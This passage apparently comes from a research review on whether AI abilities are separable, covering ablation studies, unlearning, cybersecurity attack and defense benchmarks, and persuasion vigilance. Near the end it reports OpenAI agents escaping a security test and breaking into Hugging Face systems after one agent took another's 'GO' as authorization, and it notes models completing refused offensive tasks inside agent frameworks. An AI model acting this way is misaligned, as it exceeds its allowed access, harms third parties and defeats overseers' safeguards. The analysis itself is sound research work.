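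Combining studies adds information if they test different models. Researchers convert each study's correlation to Fisher's z and average these values, weighting each by N − 3. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. One study of 12 models has a weight of 9, so ten such studies have a weight of 90, the same as a single study of 93 models. Together, the ten studies could establish independence within ±0.3, which none of them could do alone.

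Combining small studies works only if they measured the same two abilities and researchers published their results whatever they found. Studies with striking dissociations may be easier to publish, which would lower the average correlation. The studies also have to test different models. If ten studies all test the same 12 leading models, combining them averages out the quirks of individual tests, but the sample is still 12 models.

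## Evidence from damaging or retraining a model

Researchers can compare a model with an altered copy of itself even when few models are available. The two have the same size, data and developer, so these can't explain a difference in their scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 1,000 questions on finding software flaws and 80% of another 1,000 on repairing them. After researchers disable part of the model, it scores 60% on finding flaws and 79% on repairing them. The score for finding flaws fell by 19 points more than the score for repairing them, with a standard error of less than 3 points. One model is enough to show that this change affects the two abilities unequally, and using more questions makes the comparison more precise.

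The conclusion applies only to that model and that change. Another model may organize the same abilities differently. If the pattern recurs in several unrelated models, it is probably common, but researchers again need many models to establish how common it is.

### Disabling parts of a model

Ablation means disabling components of a model to learn what they contribute. A test of two abilities has four steps:

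1. Find the components that matter most for ability A.
2. Disable them, for example by setting their outputs to zero or to an average value.
3. Measure both abilities with the same questions before and after.
4. Repeat the procedure with the components that matter most for ability B.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each question had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron (a single computing unit) contributed to the change of answer, and selected the top 0.1% for each task. They then set those neurons to the values they take for the other version of the question, and tested the model on every other task.

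| Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Performance on each kind of task also fell more after the loss of its own neurons than after the loss of the other kinds' neurons, so on average these are double dissociations. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain them. In GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from one another.

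But the method tends to overlook what tasks have in common. A neuron that contributes equally to both versions of a question gets a score of zero, however important it is. The reasoning questions are in English, yet disabling the "language" neurons hardly affected performance on them, so the model must also use other neurons to read. The results are good evidence that each ability has parts that researchers can damage separately, but weaker evidence that the abilities are mostly separate, for the reason Chater gave with the prawn and peanut allergies.

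### What an ablation has to rule out

Almost any damage will hurt a fragile ability more than a robust one, so researchers need to disable the same number of components at random and check that disabling the chosen ones has a different effect. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) show why this check is needed in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. In 16 models, they selected the units that were most active during mathematics or during theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe. Disabling the "mathematics" units often hurt theory of mind more than disabling the "theory of mind" units did. Disabling units with low activity sometimes hurt performance more than disabling highly active ones.

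That last result complicates the choice of control in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which compared theory-of-mind units with the least active units. Disabling the theory-of-mind units also lowered scores on understanding implied meaning, and the study concludes that the two abilities share units. Using randomly chosen units as a control would make this conclusion safer, because the least active units may not be typical.

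Two lesions of the same size can also do very different amounts of harm, and the more harmful one may simply cross a threshold that the other doesn't reach. If researchers damage the model in several steps, they can use state-trace analysis to check whether a single resource explains the scores from both interventions.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used both random lesions and graded damage to study two types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly, while those with Wernicke's speak fluently but confusedly. The researchers trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with each type and ranked components by how much they contributed to that training. Disabling the top 0.5% to 2% lowered scores on a clinical test more than random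 damage of the same size did.

The "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions do not establish separate functions, because their effects were measured with one total score for fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming. In OLMo, a conventional model, the two kinds of lesion led to similar totals. In OLMoE, which uses only some of its components for each token, the "Wernicke" lesions lowered the total more than the "Broca" lesions did. They may have removed a different ability or just done more damage.

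Researchers who search for a lesion with a particular effect need to test it on new prompts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched 11 models for attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) whose removal made a model retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like a person with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. It found "Broca" lesions for 15 of the 22 combinations of model and task, and "Wernicke" lesions for 17. On new prompts, the lesions still damaged language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. When both types of lesion were found for the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads.

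Another intervention in the same study did work on new prompts. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's responses to patients' transcripts and to healthy people's, then added it to the model's internal activity. At least one of two experts recognized the intended type of aphasia in 44 of 76 "Broca" answers and 44 of 77 "Wernicke" answers. They saw the opposite type in only 9 and 13, respectively. This is a kind of double dissociation, but the model may have been imitating a style of speech without losing any ability.

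*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) found only a single dissociation. It disabled each unit of a small network in turn and compared errors on real and made-up words. Whenever disabling a unit affected one type of word more than the other, it was always the same type.

### Artificial aphasias

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the recent lesion studies. It compares damage to the two main kinds of component in a language model, attention components (such as the heads described above) and feed-forward components (which process each position in a text separately). Roll, Kries and colleagues damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model,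 then checked 112,426 of the models' answers for symptoms of aphasia.

Roll and colleagues compared feed-forward damage with attention damage only within the same model, layer and share of weights. Overall severity was similar, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning (by 2.20 percentage points), stock phrases (1.70) and drifting off topic (1.58). The distance between the two symptom profiles, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 3.73 points, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66. The profiles still differed when the researchers matched lesions by the number of symptoms they caused.

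They conclude that attention and feed-forward components have different functions. The profiles differ, but they are only weak evidence of a double dissociation. Six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage account for nearly all of the 3.73 points. These figures imply that any symptom that was more common after attention damage was more common by less than one point.

Damaging different layers produced a clearer crossover. Missing grammatical words and endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and errors in the sounds of words were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. As in Shallice's comparison of two patients, how common each symptom is overall can't explain this pattern. Early damage might still hide some symptoms, since a model that produces almost no intelligible text can't make a recognizable false start.

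The models' symptoms also combined differently from patients' symptoms. In a sample checked by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of 255 model texts did. Model size also limits the conclusions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between components reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

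### A test of reading and writing that failed

A brain injury can leave someone able to write but not read, or the reverse. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to find out whether the two abilities are also separable in language models, but withdrew the behavioral test after three attempts.

Saldaña Ulloa first compared two tables of numbers in the models' weights, one that converts each incoming token into an internal code and another that converts internal codes into outgoing tokens. In six Pythia models, the tables were related but far from identical, scoring between 0.23 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. This comparison concerns how a model represents tokens, so Saldaña Ulloa needed a separate test of what it can do with them.

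In the first attempt, a model counted as "comprehending" a written form if it gave the correct version a higher probability than one competitor, and as "producing" it if it wrote the correct version. The models always wrote the most probable token. Suppose a model gives *receive* a probability of 0.30, the misspelling *recieve* 0.10 and *accept* 0.35. It comprehends *receive* because the correct spelling is more probable than the misspelling, but it doesn't produce it because it writes *accept*. When each option is one token, a model can't produce a form without comprehending it, because it writes *receive* only if that token is more probable than every other, including *recieve*.

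One of the two deficits could therefore never appear. Longer words partly solved this problem, but for a fair comparison both versions needed the same number of tokens, and at least two. Only one of 50 specially written items met this requirement for both GPT-2 and Pythia. It is easy to make a similar mistake when testing how models handle software flaws. If a test counts a repair only when the model has first reported the flaw, it can never show a model repairing flaws without finding them.

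The second attempt used ablation. Saldaña Ulloa disabled one component at a time and compared the damage to comprehension with the damage to production. This requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose a lesion lowers comprehension by 1 unit and production by 4:

| Method of scaling | Comprehension | Production | Apparent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by median damage (0.5 and 0.5) | 2 | 8 | Production |
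| Divide by standard deviation (0.5 and 8) | 2 | 0.5 | Comprehension |

A few catastrophic lesions can inflate a standard deviation in this way. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of scaling, but each index had a correlation between −0.88 and −0.97 with the total size of the lesion, so the indices were measuring how badly the model was damaged overall.

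Ranking the lesions by damage solved that problem but left no usable room to detect a real effect. The difference between two ranks can't exceed 1 on the scale used, and with several hundred components, chance alone produced a largest difference of up to 0.96.

The last attempt dropped the search for selective lesions and tested whether damage to the two abilities rose and fell together. In all three models tested, it did, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 among lesions of similar severity. But the two scores had a term in common:

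comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Here a, b and c are the logarithms of the probabilities of the correct form, its competitor and the model's top choice. If a lesion lowers a by 2 and doesn't change b or c, both scores fall by 2. Even if changes in a, b and c were unrelated and equally variable, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5. In the study, changes in a explained 96% of the variance in damage to production and 57% of the variance in damage to comprehension. Removing a from both scores reduced their correlation to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance.

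The three failures show that these scores can't isolate reading from writing, because all the scores summarize the probabilities of the same next token. They don't prove Saldaña Ulloa's broader conclusion that no pair of scores based on a model's output can do so. Questions about the content of a passage might measure reading without involving the probability of a particular spelling, and Saldaña Ulloa suggests scoring longer pieces of writing. In the discussion, Saldaña Ulloa still states that the models show no behavioral dissociation, but a withdrawn test can't support that claim.

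### Removing an ability through training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning an ability by filtering its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models then scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed the prediction of biology texts less than removing whole documents did.

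This is a single dissociation, because Rathi and Radford did not try to remove biology and keep medicine. That could well be harder, since medicine depends on biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) likewise removed material related to biological threats while trying to keep general knowledge, and did not try the reverse.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with four small extra modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from each field always updated that field's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the network. Switching off a module then removed most of what the model had learned about that module's field and left its knowledge of the other fields largely intact. The same trained model could therefore lose most of its knowledge of either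 virology or cybersecurity while largely keeping the other.

Roland and colleagues scored performance as the fraction of ordinary training a model would need to predict text equally well. In one example from a simpler experiment with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. Separate models trained on filtered data gave similar results (0.99 and 0.65), so the dissociation did not require the modules.

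These results show that developers can make the fields separable by controlling what a model learns, but not that the fields are already separate inside an ordinary model. The experiment also measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, and a model might predict cybersecurity papers badly but still have some practical skill. The cybersecurity module covered the field as a whole, so the experiment did not separate attack from defense.

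### When suppression looks like removal

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but many only stop the model from using it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity away from hazardous topics without changing any weights. Accuracy on a cybersecurity test fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. These scores make it look as if the model lost one kind of knowledge and kept the rest, but switching off the redirection would restore its original performance.

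Suppressing one ability is poor evidence that it is separable from another, because suppression can work even if both use the same mechanism. For example, a developer could train a model to give wrong answers whenever someone asks for a repair, without changing its score for finding flaws. This would change the model's propensity to repair flaws but not its capability to do so.

Researchers can check for suppression by trying to bring the ability back:

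- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered "forgotten" information by adjusting a model's internal activity, without teaching it the information again.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) restored forgotten words with a few updates on harmless text. Text with similar sentence structure worked better than text on the same topic.
- Roland and colleagues retrained their models on 512 short samples from each removed field. Removal with modules withstood this better than ordinary unlearning did.

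A model that relearns a subject quickly may have kept the knowledge in suppressed form, or it may be learning the subject quickly because it knows related ones. The best way to tell is to compare it with a model that never learned the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for biology in models trained on Wikipedia. After a standard unlearning method, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to the ordinary model's level, while models trained on data filtered to remove biology needed 85 to 92 million. The researchers also confined one model's biology knowledge to certain parameters and then erased it. That model needed 92 million tokens, so its knowledge was about as thoroughly gone as if it had never learned the subject.

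When removing one ability harms another, the result is also ambiguous, because the abilities may overlap or the method may be crude. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of overlap by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed. But varying the overlap required training the models differently, which may have changed other things as well.

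### Training one ability and measuring another

Researchers can also train a model on A and see whether B improves. They need to test the reverse as well, because transfer often works better in one direction. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models with rewards for correct answers in one of six domains and tested them on all six. Mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly after training in the same domain. The paper's explanation is that models see less of these last three domains in earlier training, so they have less existing skill for training in other domains to bring out.

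If that is right, transfer partly reflects what a model has already learned, and the same two abilities could appear separate in one model and linked in another. Training order can also matter. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that results for mathematics, science, logic and puzzles depended on which subject a model trained on first.

B can improve for reasons other than a shared ability. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models remained poor at the games themselves. The study suggests that skill at satisfying constraints carried over. But the models were also rewarded for using the right answer format, which they learned early in training, so better formatting could also explain the gain. A control group trained only to format its answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

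Training on A can also make B worse. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics but lowered coding scores. So a model can get better at puzzles while getting worse at coding. The cause may be forgetting, though, which any long training on a narrow task can produce. Training a copy of the original model for equally long on unrelated material would show how much of the loss is specific to puzzles.

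## Offense and defense in cybersecurity

People debating AI and cybersecurity often mix up three questions: whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in practice, whether a model scores higher on attack or defense tasks, and whether attack and defense are different abilities. Only the third is about distinctness, and answering the first two gives little evidence about it.

AI could favor attackers even if one ability produced both attacks and repairs. As Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench*, an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all of them without breaking the software. Organizations can also be slow to install repairs. Conversely, attack and defense could be distinct abilities that AI improves equally. A model may also score higher on attack than on defense only because the defense test was harder.

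### What the tasks have in common

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, describe the usual life of a software flaw. Someone discovers it, produces a proof of concept (an input that demonstrates the flaw, for example by crashing the program) and then repairs it. An attacker instead turns the flaw into an exploit. In general terms, the tasks overlap like this:

| Step | Finding | Exploiting | Repairing |
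|---|---|---|---|
| Understand unfamiliar code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for a flaw that nobody has pointed out | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Demonstrate the flaw | Often | Yes | To check the fix |
| Gain access or control through the flaw | No | Yes | No |
| Close every route to the flaw | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the software working normally | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Different steps can require the same ability. For example, using a flaw to take control of a system and closing every route to that flaw may both depend mainly on careful reasoning about code.

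Exploiting a flaw seems to require more than finding it. *ExploitBench* (2026) graded models' progress in attacking 41 flaws in V8, a widely used and well-protected program that runs JavaScript. Eight public models routinely caused crashes but did not routinely gain full control. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control with 18 of the flaws. This is a single dissociation in the expected direction, like HM's, so exploiting may require a further ability or just more of the same one.

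A defender's proof of concept can also save an attacker much of the work of writing an exploit. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. For the 27 flaws whose proofs of concept were most dangerous, having one raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. Some of this gain follows from how the category is defined, because its proofs of concept already cause unauthorized harm or need only trivial changes to do so. The experiment shows that attackers and defenders can use the same proof of concept, but it doesn't show whether writing an exploit and writing a repair require the same ability.

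"Defense" also covers tasks that may have little in common. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of computers that attackers had broken into. Every model scored higher at detecting problems than at planning how to fix them, and the largest gap was 34.7 points, for GPT-5.5. These gaps are a reason not to treat a single defense score as a measure of both tasks, though a difference in average scores doesn't prove that the tasks require distinct abilities.

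### The attack and defense contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set out to test whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and attack the other. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all of them used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. That gave 46 team deployments:

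| Result | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' 26-point lead on the first comparison is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it disappears when a successful defense also has to keep the service running. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which could interrupt the service.

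Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defense perform comparably under realistic constraints. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the attack rate (28.3%) and the defense rate (23.9%) runs from about −14 to +22 points, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the rates are equal. If attack and defense results were independent and the true rates were equal, it would take about 330 deployments to show with 80% power that the rates are within 10 points of each other.

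The choice of success criteria largely determines which side is ahead. Attackers captured a first flag, a hidden file that proves access, in 6 of the 46 deployments and took full control in one. If a successful attack meant full control, the attack success rate would be 2%, and defense would be well ahead even by its strictest criterion. That criterion also covers matches in which the opposing agent failed to find a way in.

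The two roles also started from different positions. Defenders had the password for full control of their machine, while attackers had only an address. In addition, people redirected some of the agents. A different starting position could have changed either rate even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

The contest used only one model, so even a perfectly fair version of it could not show whether attack and defense are distinct capabilities. In the published results, 8 of the 13 teams that broke in also patched a flaw, compared with 17 of the 33 that did not break in. The correlation across deployments is only 0.09, but it does not measure how the two abilities vary between models. Because every team used the same model, the differences between teams come from the machines, chance and occasional human help.

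### Benchmarks that test several models on both sides

Shi and colleagues tested seven models on real flaws in open-source programs. In the finding test, a model received only the code and had to produce an input that crashed the program. In the repair test, it received a crashing input and the crash report and had to write a fix. Each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

| Model | Tasks | Finding | Repairing |
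|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 24.9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 18.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 30.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 29.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 39.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 67.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 47.4% | 83.0% |

Among the first four models, the two scores have a correlation of −0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.99 to 0.89. Among all seven, the correlation is 0.47, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.90, although the newer models took a larger set of tasks. Leaving out GPT-5.2-Codex raises the correlation to 0.85. These data fit either two unrelated abilities or a single one. The positive correlation could also reflect general ability, since the three newer models are better at both tasks.

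Comparing individual models is more informative, because each attempted hundreds of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5.2-Codex by 18.9 points on repairing and trailed it by 12.1 points on finding. Chance would typically produce differences of about 2.5 points, and both gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for the choice of this pair from six possible pairs. This meets Shallice's requirement for a double dissociation, so the scores probably depend on more than one variable.

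However, the second variable could be the harness rather than a second ability, because each model ran in its own developer's harness. The crossover remained when Sonnet 4.5 ran in another harness, OpenHands, where it scored 9.3% on finding and 68.9% on repairing. But GPT-5.2-Codex ran only in its developer's harness, which may have suited finding better than repairing.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex show a similar crossover, but the cost limit may explain it. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs in the test without hints stopped at the $10 limit. Without the limit, it found and fixed a flaw in 34.1% of tasks, so it must have triggered a crash in at least that many, more than GPT-5.2-Codex did with the limit. A change in budget can look like a selective change in ability. Removing the limit for Opus 4.6 raised its finding score from 39.7% to 66.3%, but its repair score only from 84.1% to 85.8%.

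In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested eight models in 15 configurations on both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at finding vulnerabilities, with 47.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at exploiting them, with 61.1%. Peng, Wu and Zhou suggest that the two tasks favor different capabilities, and write that a model's rank on one doesn't predict its performance on the other.

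The evidence for this is weak. Averaging each model's configurations gives a correlation of 0.22, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.80. The exploit scores cover only 24 flaws, so noise may have lowered the correlation. The most striking contrast is between two versions of Gemini:

| Model | Finding (120 flaws) | Exploiting (24 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |

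The newer version is clearly better at finding flaws. The older version scored 13.8 points higher at exploiting them, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size with so few flaws, so only half of the double dissociation is established.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents tested on exploiting succeeded in any of its 22 attempts. On the older tasks, most configurations had scored higher on exploiting than on finding. The order reversed because the new exploit test was much harder. Agents had to prepare and carry out a profitable attack without hints.

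Neither benchmark compares exploiting vulnerabilities with repairing them, which is the closest match to offense and defense because both sides involve finding them. BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers finding, exploiting and repairing, but Shi and colleagues note that it has only 40 tasks. A model that succeeds on half of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%, so moderate differences between the model's three scores would be hard to distinguish from chance.

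### Refusals and unequal tests

Another difficulty with newer benchmarks is that developers now block many of the tasks. Saebo and colleagues divided each of 430 tasks into explaining a flaw, producing a proof of concept and writing an exploit. Five of the seven closed models they tested refused every proof of concept and every exploit. Across all seven, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's filters, including cases where the provider switched the request to another model.

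Claude Opus 5.5 therefore scored zero on exploits, although it succeeded on 78.1% of the checked tasks that it accepted, all of which were explanations. Its scores alone would suggest an extreme dissociation between analysis and attack. A correlation between the two scores across the closed models would mostly reflect their providers' refusal policies. Two other models had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit in 12 tasks that Saebo and colleagues recorded as refused, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

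The three open models rarely refused. They succeeded on 62% to 68% of the lower-risk tasks and 59% to 64% of the higher-risk ones. These similar averages don't show that the tasks require the same ability, and three models are too few for a useful correlation.

Results from separate attack and defense benchmarks may be hard to combine. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that assessment methods are often incomparable. One reason, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, is that running an attack shows whether it works, but a repair that stops one attack may leave variants open or disable a useful feature. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, both the ability and the method differ between the benchmarks, so a low correlation between their scores could come from either difference.

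In their own benchmark, agents must find and fix flaws without being told what is wrong. A repair counts only if it blocks the testers' attacks and the software still works. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 11 agents, at 67.1%. Requests blocked by a provider's filter count as failures, so these scores may also understate ability.

Two of the open models were tested on both this benchmark and the one by Saebo and colleagues. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% on finding and fixing flaws, and GLM 5.3 scored 42.0%. On the higher-risk tasks in the other benchmark, the two were at most about 4 points apart. These scores don't establish that the models differ in defense but not in offense. Only 162 of the higher-risk tasks had a reliable check of the answer, so the true gap there could be as large as 15 points, about the same as the gap in defense. The two benchmarks also used different harnesses.

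### Reducing cyber abilities selectively

In their public statements, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly treat offense and defense as a single group of abilities. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) similarly describes the research field as a "shared capability space" and classifies 60 of 113 security systems as offensive or dual-use. This reasonably describes how people can use the systems, but it doesn't show that a model's skill at attack rises and falls with its skill at defense.

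Anthropic's effort to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest thing to a claim of selective change. The announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, refers to cyber capabilities as a whole and describes them as less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. If the effort worked, it separated cybersecurity from other skills, which doesn't show that attack can be separated from defense.

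There is some indirect evidence that the effort worked. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports better results than Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the two models' cyber abilities as similar. A selective reduction would produce this pattern, but so could other differences in training. A copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort would be a much better comparison than Opus 4.6.

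Anthropic's block on exploits in Claude Opus 5 only suppresses offensive ability, so it is not evidence that offense and defense are separate abilities. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes models that often refused offensive tasks when used directly but completed them inside an agent framework.

Developers could get better evidence by training one copy of a model to repair flaws and another to exploit them, in a secure setting, and testing both copies on both tasks with the filters off. If each copy improved only at its own task, developers would have reason to think they could strengthen defense without strengthening attack. To find out whether they could also remove attack skills and keep defensive ones, they would need to try unlearning and then check how quickly the model regained the attack skills.

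## Persuading and resisting persuasion

A persuasion score depends partly on the listener, whereas researchers can check an exploit by running it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behavior through communication. Persuasion in this sense includes rational persuasion, which openly uses arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly, for example through deception. Susceptibility is how much such efforts change what a model believes or does.

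A vigilant model rejects bad advice but still uses good advice, so vigilance is more than low susceptibility. One way to tell good advice from bad is to consider what the source stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, call this motivational vigilance and give the example of judging the claims in a sales pitch. According to Robinson and colleagues, that study found models could do this very well in controlled experiments but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

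Robinson and colleagues also describe a failure of vigilance outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. In its written reasoning, one agent at first ruled out harming real infrastructure. After another agent posted "GO" on an improvised message board, the first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code.

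Most research has measured either persuasion or resistance, but not both. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* that earlier studies of persuasive models had not comprehensively evaluated the two together.

### Stubbornness is not vigilance

A model that ignores all advice can't fall for bad advice, so a test that uses only bad advice will give it a high score. Robinson and colleagues tested six models with both kinds of advice in three settings:

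- In web navigation (4 tasks), the model follows links to a safe download of a video game and has to avoid viruses.
- In online commerce (10 tasks), it picks the best of four deals and has to avoid a scam.
- In code merging (10 tasks), it chooses which of four proposed changes safely fixes a flaw.

The models succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice from GPT-5, and 31% with its bad advice. A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised their success rate with bad advice to 49% but lowered it with good advice to 76%. The warning made the models more suspicious of advice in general.

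Robinson and colleagues then built a "vigilance harness", a program that prompts the model separately for the adviser's recommendation, a rating of that action from −1 to 1, and the action the model would take without advice. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the harness compares λ, its estimate of the adviser's usefulness, with τ, an estimate of the model's own success rate. It follows the adviser only if λ is higher.

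If λ starts at 0.5, their equations give this value after the first piece of advice:

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

where v is the model's rating of the recommended action. Since v lies between −1 and 1, λ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. In online commerce and code merging the model makes only one decision, so the choice of τ can make the harness gullible, selective or stubborn. The table shows average success in those two settings:

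| τ | What the harness does | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always follows the advice | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Follows advice rated above zero | 57% | 97% |
| 0.8 | Never follows the advice | 67% | 69% |
| No harness | | 31% | 95% |

The stubborn version does best when the advice is bad, although it doesn't use the model's ratings. The selective version is more vigilant, but only the results with good advice show this.

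Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the model's own success rate, which is about 0.7. The harness then follows a single piece of advice only if the model rates it above about 0.9. In these two settings it scored 65% with bad advice and 78% with good advice, so much of its protection comes from ignoring advice. That may be sensible where bad advice is common or especially harmful. In web navigation, where advice arrives at every step, this value of τ did better than 0.5 with both good and bad advice.

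### Six models and one correlation

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, used a puzzle game and described puzzle-solving, persuasion and vigilance as dissociable. The October version doesn't compare how well the six models persuade, because GPT-5 gives all the advice. It bases its claim that performance is dissociable from vigilance on a correlation of 0.28 between success when working alone and success when given bad advice. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial link.

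The correlation also depends heavily on which of the published scores we include and how we combine them. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved every web navigation task alone and 75% of them under bad advice. Without that one pair of scores, the correlation is −0.15. If we instead average each model's scores across the three settings, the correlation is 0.51, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.93. Such different results are unsurprising when a setting has only 4 or 10 tasks and a single web navigation task is worth 25 percentage points.

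The models' performance was also too similar to show whether vigilance rises with performance. Their average scores without advice ranged only from 67% to 74%, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

Success under bad advice measures task ability as well as vigilance, since a model that ignores the advice still has to solve the task. An alternative is to measure how far bad advice lowers each model's score. Robinson and colleagues did this and reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped most (48 points) and Gemini 3.6 Flash least (28 points).

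But the drop contains the score without advice. If x is that score and y is the score under bad advice, then

covariance of x and (x − y) = variance of x − covariance of x and y

Even if x and y were unrelated, x would therefore be positively correlated with the drop. In these data, x has a standard deviation of about 12 points and y of about 17, so the correlation would be 0.58. The actual correlation is 0.41, which is lower than we would expect if the two scores were unrelated. A researcher who saw only the 0.41 might still conclude that better models are less vigilant.

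Luck contributes to the same pattern, because a model that scores well alone by chance can show a larger drop under bad advice. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each model alone twice, using the first run to identify the tasks it can solve and the second to estimate how many of those it would fail without bad advice. Failures beyond that number under bad advice are better evidence of poor vigilance.

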